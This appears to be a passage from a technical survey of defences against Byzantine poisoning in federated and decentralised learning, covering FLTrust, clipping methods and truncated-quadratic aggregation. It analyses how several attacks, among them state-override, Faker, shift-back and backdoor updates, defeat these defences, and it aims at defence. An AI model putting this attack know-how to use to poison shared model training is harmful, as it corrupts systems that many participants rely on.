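Allouah and colleagues tested how the initial model affects ARC by multiplying a good set of starting parameters by factors of up to 5. In the most extreme data split on MNIST, ARC improved accuracy by about 70 percentage points with the original parameters. Accuracy with ARC began to fall noticeably at a factor of 4, and at 5 it was about 10%, no better than without ARC. Training without attackers did similarly badly at a factor of 5, so the poor initial model probably contributed more to this failure than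 the attack did.

They did not test ARC against ROP. ARC clips around zero, so attackers gain nothing from knowing the previous aggregate, but it limits only the length of a false update and leaves its direction unchanged. In the worked example without momentum, the true gradient has length about 1 and each honest update about 10. A false update of length 10 at right angles to the gradient would pass through ARC almost unchanged, and the aggregator that runs next would have to handle it.

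### Discarding distant updates

Under the Huber loss, a distant update keeps pulling with the same force however far away it is. Wang and colleagues (July 2026) argue that this makes repeated clipping biased, and propose the truncated-quadratic loss instead. It equals ½u² up to the radius τ and stays at ½τ² beyond it, so distant updates have no pull at all. Each step is then

v_new = v + (1/n) × (the sum of xᵢ − v over the updates within τ of v)

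In one illustration, ten honest points are scattered around (0, 0) and nine false ones around (10, 10). The Huber aggregator moves away from the honest mean even when it starts there, while the truncated-quadratic aggregator settles close to it.

They also give a formula for the bias of repeated clipping. Let V be the honest variance, and let Δ measure how closely the false updates agree on a direction, from 0 if their pulls cancel to 1 if they all pull the same way. With a radius chosen for the current spread, the squared error is

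V × δΔ²/(1 − (1 + Δ²)δ)

provided that δ is small enough for the server to leave the honest updates unclipped. When Δ = 1, this is V × δ/(1 − 2δ). That is also V × f/(n − 2f), the lowest error that any aggregator can guarantee in the worst case. Under these conditions, then, repeated clipping with the right radius is already as good as possible against a fully coordinated attack.

The truncated-quadratic aggregator cannot have a better worst case, and attackers can reach the same error by staying just inside its radius. Suppose that V = 1 and 5 of 25 workers are Byzantine. Wang and colleagues' formula for the radius is

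τ² = ((1 − δ)/δ) × (D² + V)

where D is the distance from v to the honest mean. If the attackers all send an update 2.89 from the honest mean and the server includes them, v settles at 0.58 from the mean. There the radius is 2.31 and the attackers are exactly 2.31 from v, so the server keeps including them. The squared error is 0.33, the same as the bias of repeated clipping.

The result also depends on the starting point, because the truncated-quadratic loss is not convex. If the server in this example starts at the honest mean, the radius is 2, and the server discards the attackers' updates and makes no error. If it starts at a distance of 2 from the honest mean, at right angles to the attackers' direction, the radius is about 4.5 and it includes their updates. The published algorithm does not specify a starting point. If the server started from the previous aggregate, attackers would again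 have a reason to predict that aggregate.

The proven κ is 4δ/(1 − 2√(δ(1 − δ))), which Wang and colleagues also prove for Huber aggregation. It is 4 when 20% of the workers are Byzantine and 79 when 40% are. The earlier bounds for Krum were 8 and 18, so the new guarantee is better at 20% and much worse at 40%.

### Estimating the spread

The server does not know the honest mean or variance, so Wang and colleagues estimate both from all the updates. They use the coordinate-wise median for the mean. For the variance, they square the median absolute deviation of each parameter, which is the median distance of the n values from their own median, and add up the squares. On MNIST, the estimated radius worked about as well as one calculated from the true honest values.

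For normally distributed values, the median absolute deviation is about 0.67 standard deviations. Statisticians usually multiply it by 1.48 to correct for this, but the published formula omits this correction, so without attackers it puts the variance at less than half its true value. If v is near the centre and the server assumes that 40% of workers are Byzantine, the radius is 0.83 times the typical distance of an honest update, so the server would discard most honest updates. False updates widen the estimate and hide this problem only if they are far from the median.

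Wang and colleagues tested their aggregator with 20 workers on MNIST and 25 on CIFAR-10, each with partly different data. The table gives the lowest accuracy under any of six attacks, taken from the individual results because the paper's own worst-case figures contain a few errors:

| Aggregator | MNIST, 5 attackers | MNIST, 7 attackers | CIFAR-10, 2 attackers | CIFAR-10, 4 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
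| Coordinate-wise median | 88.1% | 57.8% | 59.9% | 51.2% |
| Geometric median | 21.6% | 9.5% | 58.8% | 53.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 87.9% | 31.7% | 56.0% | 46.8% |
| Krum | 12.6% | 65.0% | 35.1% | 39.9% |
| Huber | 9.8% | 9.8% | 11.3% | 42.2% |
| Truncated-quadratic | 95.0% | 91.5% | 67.4% | 68.2% |

The new aggregator's worst-case result is the best in every column, and its accuracy stayed about the same when the server assumed the largest possible minority of attackers instead of the true number. In the MNIST tests under inner-product manipulation, it also outperformed the other aggregators when they were combined with bucketing or nearest-neighbour mixing.

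Much of the aggregator's lead comes from tests with very long false updates, which suit a method that discards distant updates. Wang and colleagues enlarged inner-product manipulation so that, with 4 attackers among 25 workers, each false update was almost 16 times as long as the honest mean. Against the small shifts of "A Little Is Enough", the aggregator did no better than Huber aggregation. With 7 attackers on MNIST, it reached 91.5% and Huber aggregation reached 94.3%.

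The theory of bias does not fully explain the Huber results either. The bias should grow with the share of attackers, but under inner-product manipulation on CIFAR-10, the accuracy of Huber aggregation rose from 11% with two attackers to 36% with three and 42% with four. The false updates became shorter as the number of attackers rose, and the recommended radius also shrinks, so the choice of radius may account for part of the failure. Under bit-flipping, accuracy fell from 67% to 60%, as the theory predicts.

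Wang and colleagues did not test either aggregator against ROP. The truncated-quadratic aggregator would have more difficulty with ROP than with the enlarged attack, because an attacker using ROP can place false updates close enough to the honest ones to stay within the radius.

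## References held by the server or by each worker

The methods in the previous section take the reference, the radius or both from the current updates, so attackers have some influence over these values. A server or worker can instead measure updates against something it holds itself, such as a small set of clean data, its own copy of the model, or the length of the last training step. Attackers don't send any of these, but their earlier updates can still influence some of them by changing the model.

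### A server with clean data

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, give the server a small "root dataset" that it has collected and checked itself. One round works as follows:

1. The server sends out the model. Each worker trains it on its own data and returns the change in the parameters, gᵢ.
2. The server trains the same model on the root dataset and obtains its own change, g₀.
3. It gives each worker a trust score cᵢ, which is the cosine similarity between gᵢ and g₀, or zero if that is negative.
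4. It rescales every gᵢ to the length of g₀.
5. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores, and adds a multiple α of the result to the model.

Suppose g₀ is (2, 0), two honest workers send (4, 0) and (1, 1), and a Byzantine worker sends (−60, 0). The trust scores are 1, 0.71 and 0. The honest updates become (2, 0) and (1.41, 1.41) after rescaling, and their weighted average is (1.76, 0.59).

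Attackers can influence g₀ only through the current model. Even if they have made the model worse, g₀ still points in a direction that lowers its loss on the root data. The reference in centred clipping is not corrected in this way.

Cao and colleagues tested what each part of the rule contributes, using MNIST with different data at each worker. Without rescaling, a scaling attack raised the error rate from 5% to 94%. Without the cut-off at zero, the error rate was 28% with no attack and at least 90% under every attack. A variant that only shortened updates longer than g₀ had a 6% error rate throughout, almost the same as the full rule's. This variant is norm clipping around zero, with a trusted radius and trust scores as weights.

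### Results with good and biased root data

The main tests used six datasets, 100 root examples and a Byzantine share of 20%. The attackers used label-flipping, attacks optimised against Krum and the trimmed mean, a backdoor attack with enlarged updates, and an adaptive attack designed for FLTrust. These are the error rates on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Plain average | Krum | Trimmed mean | Coordinate-wise median | FLTrust |
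|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 54% | 24% | 25% | 18% |
| Label-flipping | 21% | 56% | 27% | 45% | 18% |
| Designed for Krum | 24% | 90% | 52% | 64% | 18% |
| Designed for the trimmed mean | 81% | 51% | 72% | 75% | 20% |
| Enlarged backdoor | 90% | 44% | 22% | 25% | 18% |
| Designed for FLTrust | 90% | 58% | 69% | 82% | 20% |

The backdoor worked on 96% of its targets under the trimmed mean and the median, and on 2% under FLTrust. Under the untargeted attacks, FLTrust's error was at most 4 percentage points above that of plain averaging without attackers on all six datasets. The workers' data mattered, since a server that trained on the MNIST root data alone had an error of 21%. The comparison did not include centred clipping or worker momentum.

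These results depend on representative root data. Cao and colleagues also took a growing share of the root examples from a single class, where 10% is the unbiased share:

| Share from one class | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, adaptive attack | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 6% | 18% | 20% |
| 40% | 6% | 8% | 18% | 27% |
| 60% | 8% | 13% | 21% | 68% |
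| 80% | 11% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 80% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

A server might not notice that its root data is biased before an attack. When 60% of the CIFAR-10 root data came from one class, training without an attack lost only 3 percentage points of accuracy, but the adaptive attack raised the error to 68%.

Cao and colleagues consider a clean dataset practical to collect because it can be small. They cite Google, whose employees typed on its keyboard app to create such data for next-word prediction. Raynal, Pasquini and Troncoso (2023), in *Can Decentralized Learning be more robust than Federated Learning?*, object that it is hard to obtain clean data that generalise across all the workers' datasets. Clean data are easier to obtain when a company has already trained a model on its own data and uses federated learning only to fine-tune it. In *Federated Art Chase* (2026), the server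 keeps 1,000 images from that earlier stage and applies FLTrust to the part of the model still in training. If every trust score is zero, which would make the original formula divide by zero, the server uses g₀ itself.

### Attacks designed for trust scores

Cao and colleagues state a convergence theorem for any number of Byzantine workers. It assumes that all the data, including the root data, come from the same distribution. It also assumes a loss that curves upwards by at least μ everywhere and whose gradient changes by at most K times the distance moved. According to the theorem, each round multiplies the distance to the best model by at most

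√(1 − μ²/(4K²)) + 2αK + (a term for sampling noise)

apart from an error that falls as the root dataset grows. This cannot be right for small steps. Take the loss ½‖x‖², for which μ = K = 1, with exact gradients and no attackers. FLTrust then makes ordinary gradient steps, which multiply the distance by 1 − α. With α = 0.01 that is 0.99, whereas the formula gives 0.886. The square root matches a standard bound for gradient descent with α = μ/(2K²), but with that α the whole expression is always greater than 1 and guarantees no convergence. The case for FLTrust therefore rests on its experiments.

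There is also a reason to expect stronger attacks to succeed when updates are noisy. In the worked example from earlier sections, the true gradient has length 1, each honest update contains noise of length 10, and 5 of 25 workers are Byzantine. Suppose g₀ is as noisy as an honest update and the attackers know it:

1. An honest update and g₀ have only the true gradient in common, so their cosine similarity is 1/(1² + 10²), or about 0.01. The 20 honest workers have a combined trust score of about 0.2.
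2. Each attacker sends a vector at about 73 degrees to g₀, with the rest of its length in an agreed sideways direction. Its trust score is 0.3, so the five attackers together have 1.5, or 88% of the weight.
3. After rescaling, the aggregate moves about 8.5 sideways and only 0.4 along the true gradient.

Worker momentum changes the outcome, provided that the server averages g₀ over time in the same way. The attackers choose the angle with the largest sideways effect in each case:

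| Momentum β | Honest trust score | Movement along the true gradient | Sideways movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 8.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.18 |

With β = 0.99, the result is slightly better than that of one-step centred clipping, which moved 0.65 forwards and 0.20 sideways under a reference-point attack. Without momentum, it is far worse. Keeping g₀ secret would help only partly, because an attacker who sent an accurate estimate of the true gradient would have a similarity of 0.1 with g₀, ten times an honest worker's.

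Cao and colleagues gave their adaptive attacker full knowledge, including g₀, but it did little damage when the root data were representative. On some datasets, accuracy held up with 60% of the workers Byzantine. However, the attacker's search was weak. In each round it started from the attack on the trimmed mean and adjusted each false update with 100 small steps, each along a single random direction. The MNIST network has more than 100,000 parameters, so this covers very little of the space. The attacker also tried to reverse the current step rather than build up a sideways drift, as relocated orthogonal perturbation does. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist.

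*Poisoning with A Pill* (2024) supports the concern. Existing attacks often produced updates more than 90 degrees from g₀, so FLTrust ignored them. After the paper's method disguised these updates, their angles to g₀ were similar to or smaller than those of honest updates, and FLTrust gave them more weight.

Wang, Hu and Zou (2023), in *Can We Trust the Similarity Measurement in Federated Learning?*, describe Faker, an attack that needs only one attacker, who knows the defence and its own honestly trained model. Faker multiplies each parameter by a different positive number, so the result always has a positive cosine similarity with the original vector, however distorted it is. They report that, across seven datasets and eight defences, Faker reduced accuracy by 1.1 to 9 times as much as earlier attacks. Their formulas compare whole models, while FLTrust compares updates. Two versions of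 a model from the same round are usually almost parallel, so comparing them is a much weaker check than comparing updates. As a defence, they propose measuring similarity on a random selection of parameters that the attacker cannot predict. This should work best against changes concentrated in a few parameters, since a large random selection otherwise gives about the same similarity as the whole vector.

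### Each worker as its own reference

Without a server, workers can train by exchanging models with their neighbours in a network. Each worker i has its own model xᵢ, takes a training step and then averages its model with its neighbours', giving neighbour j the weight Wᵢⱼ. He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, add clipping around the worker's own model:

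xᵢ ← xᵢ + (the sum of Wᵢⱼ · clip_τ(xⱼ − xᵢ) over the neighbours j)

In self-centred clipping, Byzantine neighbours with a total weight of δᵢ can move worker i's model by at most δᵢτ in a round. This limit does not depend directly on their share of the whole network, so one Byzantine worker linked to everyone can do more harm than many with few links.

The best radius follows from the same balance as in centred clipping, except that clipping an honest neighbour at distance dᵢⱼ now adds an error of at most Wᵢⱼdᵢⱼ²/τ. The total equals the attackers' δᵢτ when

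τ² = (1/δᵢ) · (the sum of Wᵢⱼdᵢⱼ² over the honest neighbours)

with an average over random noise in place of dᵢⱼ². Suppose a worker gives itself and four neighbours a weight of 1/5 each. One neighbour is Byzantine and the other three are at distance 1. Then τ² = 0.6/0.2 = 3, so the radius is about 1.7 and the attacker can move the worker by about 0.35.

To use this formula, a worker has to know which neighbours are honest. *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024) points out that this contradicts the basic assumption of the field. He et al. also give an adaptive rule that sets the radius from the closest neighbours, and report that it worked well in all their experiments. But some of those neighbours may be Byzantine, so attackers can again influence the radius.

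The guarantee depends on how well the honest workers are connected to each other. Let λ be the spectral gap of their network, which is 1 if they are all directly linked and approaches 0 as the network comes close to splitting. One round of plain averaging without attackers multiplies the typical distance between a model and the average by at most 1 − λ. With attackers and the right radius, the factor becomes

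1 − λ + c√δₘₐₓ

where δₘₐₓ here is the largest δᵢ and c is a constant that the theorem does not specify. The honest models are certain to come closer together only if c√δₘₐₓ is less than λ. After long training, the remaining squared gradient is of order δₘₐₓG²/λ², where G² is the heterogeneity. In one of the paper's test networks λ was 0.131, so δₘₐₓ would have to be below 0.017/c². He and colleagues describe λ = 0.35 with 10% attackers as a safe case, but this fits the formula only if c is less than about 1.1.

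Some attacks are impossible to resist when workers are poorly connected. He et al. prove this with two large groups of workers, A and B, each fully connected internally. Everyone in A holds the number 0. A has one link to B and another to a Byzantine worker, who pretends to represent a third group just like B. In one case, B holds 0 and the fake group claims to hold 1, so the honest average is 0. In the other, B holds 1 and the fake group claims to hold 0, so the honest average is 0.5. The workers in A can't tell the two cases apart, so their estimate of the average must be off by at least 0.25 in one of them, even though the attacker controls only a tiny fraction of the links.

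The same two-group network also shows an advantage of clipping. He and colleagues gave one group the MNIST digits 0 to 4 and the other 5 to 9, with no attackers. With the geometric median or the trimmed mean, workers treated the single message from the other group as an outlier, and accuracy stopped at 50%. Self-centred clipping did as well as plain averaging. It was also consistently best in two better-connected networks with about ten honest workers and two attackers. Those attackers used label-flipping, bit-flipping, inner-product manipulation and "A Little Is Enough", none of which builds its message around the receiving worker's model.

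### Attacks on a worker's own model

A worker cannot keep its reference secret, because it sends its model to its neighbours every round. He et al. exploit this in their own dissensus attack. The attacker adds to the victim's model xᵢ a push opposite to the honest neighbours' pull. If the push stays within the clipping radius, it can cancel that pull. As the attackers' weight increased, accuracy under self-centred clipping fell sharply in the two-group network. With many attackers, the average of all the honest models did worse than the average within each group, which suggests the groups were learning different models.

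Raynal and colleagues use the same knowledge for two more ambitious attacks. In a state-override attack, the attacker sends each neighbour a different message, chosen to offset what it receives from honest workers and move its model towards one the attacker has chosen. The affected workers then pass the change on. In a sandtrap attack, the attacker isolates one victim so that it stops learning from the others. Both attacks assume that the attacker can see all messages, although an attacker who sees everything a victim receives can already override that victim's model.

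They tested eight honest workers and one attacker on MNIST with different data at each worker. The torus is a grid in which everyone has four neighbours, and the dumbbell is a small version of the two-group network. The target of the state-override attack was a model with every parameter at zero. The table gives average accuracy after 300 rounds:

| | Torus, ideal radius | Torus, τ = 1 | Dumbbell, ideal radius | Dumbbell, τ = 1 |
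|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 83.9% | 87.0% | 62.6% | 80.8% |
| State-override | 9.8% | 9.8% | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| Sandtrap, victim | 15.4% | 9.2% | 23.5% | 9.0% |
| Sandtrap, other workers | 62.1% | 49.4% | 43.3% | 35.3% |

The state-override attack brought every worker to the target within 150 rounds. The attack was faster with the ideal radius, which used perfect knowledge of which workers were honest. The attacker drove honest models apart, which increased the distances in the formula for the radius and raised it to as much as 1,000 times its normal value.

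A simple calculation shows why clipping with τ = 1 was not enough. If each worker gives itself and its four neighbours a weight of 1/5, the attacker can move each of its neighbours in the torus by 0.2 a round, which moves the average of the eight honest models by 0.1. Raynal and colleagues used a step size of 0.01, so a gradient of length 1 moves a model by 0.01. The attacker's push on the average is ten times as large, and it accumulates because each worker's poisoned model becomes its next reference. In one run, the models began at a distance of about 9 from the target (a squared distance of 82). At 0.1 a round, the average would reach the target in about 90 rounds.

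Raynal and colleagues say that their tests met all of the method's assumptions, but the convergence theorem probably does not cover those tests. With weights of 1/5, the honest part of the torus has λ = 0.4 and δₘₐₓ = 0.2, so the guarantee holds only if c is less than 0.9. It is probably larger, because c² plays a similar role to the constants of 8 and 22 in the one-step proof for centred clipping. The attack is therefore consistent with the theorem, but it shows how little the theorem protects workers with few neighbours.

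More connections would help, since an attacker's weight falls as each worker is connected to more honest neighbours. But attackers can seek connections too, and Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso (2022) note in *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning* that peer-to-peer systems usually let users choose their neighbours freely. Raynal and colleagues found that, under a simple noise attack, robust aggregation gave almost the same accuracy in a fully connected network as with a server. However, connecting every worker to every other makes the number of messages grow with the square of the number of workers, which removes one of the main reasons for doing without a server.

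### Clipping the change in each gradient

In large federated systems, the server usually selects only some workers for each round, so attackers who are a minority overall may be a majority in a particular round. If 20 of 100 workers are Byzantine and the server picks five at random, at least three of the five are Byzantine in 5.3% of rounds. In those rounds, the attackers can set the median to any value they choose.

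*Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization*, a doctoral thesis by Grigorii Malinovskii, proves that clipping gradient differences can make such training robust. In outline, the method works like this:

1. The server keeps a running estimate gₜ of the gradient and moves the model to xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γgₜ.
2. Each chosen worker computes its gradient at both the old and the new model and sends the difference.
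3. The server clips each difference to a length τ proportional to ‖xₜ₊₁ − xₜ‖, the length of its last step. It then aggregates the results and adds them to gₜ.
4. Occasionally, it replaces the estimate with a fresh one, made from complete gradients from a larger group.

The radius works because of smoothness. If a loss curves by at most K in any direction, moving the model by a distance r changes its gradient by at most Kr. For the loss ½ax², for example, the gradient is ax and changes by exactly ar. Every honest worker's difference therefore satisfies

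‖∇Lᵢ(xₜ₊₁) − ∇Lᵢ(xₜ)‖ ≤ K‖xₜ₊₁ − xₜ‖ = Kγ‖gₜ‖

With τ equal to the right-hand side, the server never clips an honest difference, even if the workers have very different data. Their gradients may be far apart, but none of them can change much in a short step. A worker that uses random batches needs to use the same batch at both points, or the noise will not cancel.

The bound also limits the damage when every chosen worker is Byzantine. The clipped differences and the true average difference all have length at most τ. If the aggregator returns a vector no longer than τ, the error is at most 2τ, or 2Kγ‖gₜ‖. With Kγ = 0.01, one bad round changes the estimate by at most 2% of its length. The server calculates the radius from its own last step, so attackers cannot enlarge it with a long message. Unlike a fixed radius, it also shrinks as training converges.

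### The shift-back attack

In a shift-back attack, Byzantine workers behave honestly until a round in which they are the majority, then send a vector that returns the model to its starting point. The following example, which is not from the thesis, shows the effect of clipping.

Suppose the loss is ½x², so K = 1, and training starts at x = 100 with γ = 0.1. After some rounds x = 1 and the estimate is exact, so the server moves to 0.9. The honest difference is −0.1, but the attackers have a majority and send −992, so the median aggregator returns −992. Without clipping, the estimate becomes −991 and the next step takes x back to 100. If this happens every 19 rounds on average, a typical run of undisturbed training only takes x from 100 to about 14.

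With a clipping threshold τ of 0.1, the server clips −992 to −0.1. In this example, an honest worker would have sent the same value, so the attack has no effect. The attackers do better by sending a large positive number. The server clips it to 0.1, and the estimate becomes 1.1 instead of 0.9. The next step is too long but still goes in the right direction.

The error of 0.2 stays in the estimate after the attackers lose their majority. If later differences were all honest, x would settle at −0.2 instead of 0. Further bad rounds could add to the error, so the server needs fresh estimates. With 20 Byzantine workers, any group of at least 41 has an honest majority, though the error bounds for medians are very large when the majority is so small. Fresh estimates also bring back the permanent error from heterogeneity, because workers then send whole gradients.

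K is another weak point, because the server needs its value and that value is hard to determine for a neural network. If the server's value is ten times too high, attackers can do ten times as much damage in a bad round. If it is too low, the server clips differences sent by honest workers, and its estimate falls behind the true gradient.

### What each method has to trust

| Method | What has to be right | What attackers can still do |
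|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | The root data are clean and representative | Push in any direction less than 90 degrees from g₀ |
| Self-centred clipping | The radius suits the honest neighbours, who are well connected | Move a worker by up to δᵢτ a round, with the error carried into its next reference |
| Clipped gradient differences | K is known, and honest workers are a majority when the server makes a fresh estimate | Add an error of up to 2τ in a bad round, which lasts until the next fresh estimate |

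Of the three, only FLTrust uses information that does not depend on how many workers are honest. Clipped differences can withstand an occasional Byzantine majority but not a permanent one, because a permanent majority would make the fresh estimates false too. In self-centred clipping, a worker's own data play a similar role to FLTrust's root data, but only through a small training step each round, which Raynal and colleagues' attacker easily outweighed.

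Some of these conditions are also easier to check than others. A company can inspect 100 root examples by hand and compare their classes with those it expects in use. It can lower its estimate of K until training without attackers starts to get worse, though a value that works at one stage of training may not work at another. Checking is hardest for a worker in a network without a server, because the connections among honest workers depend on which workers are honest, which is unknown.
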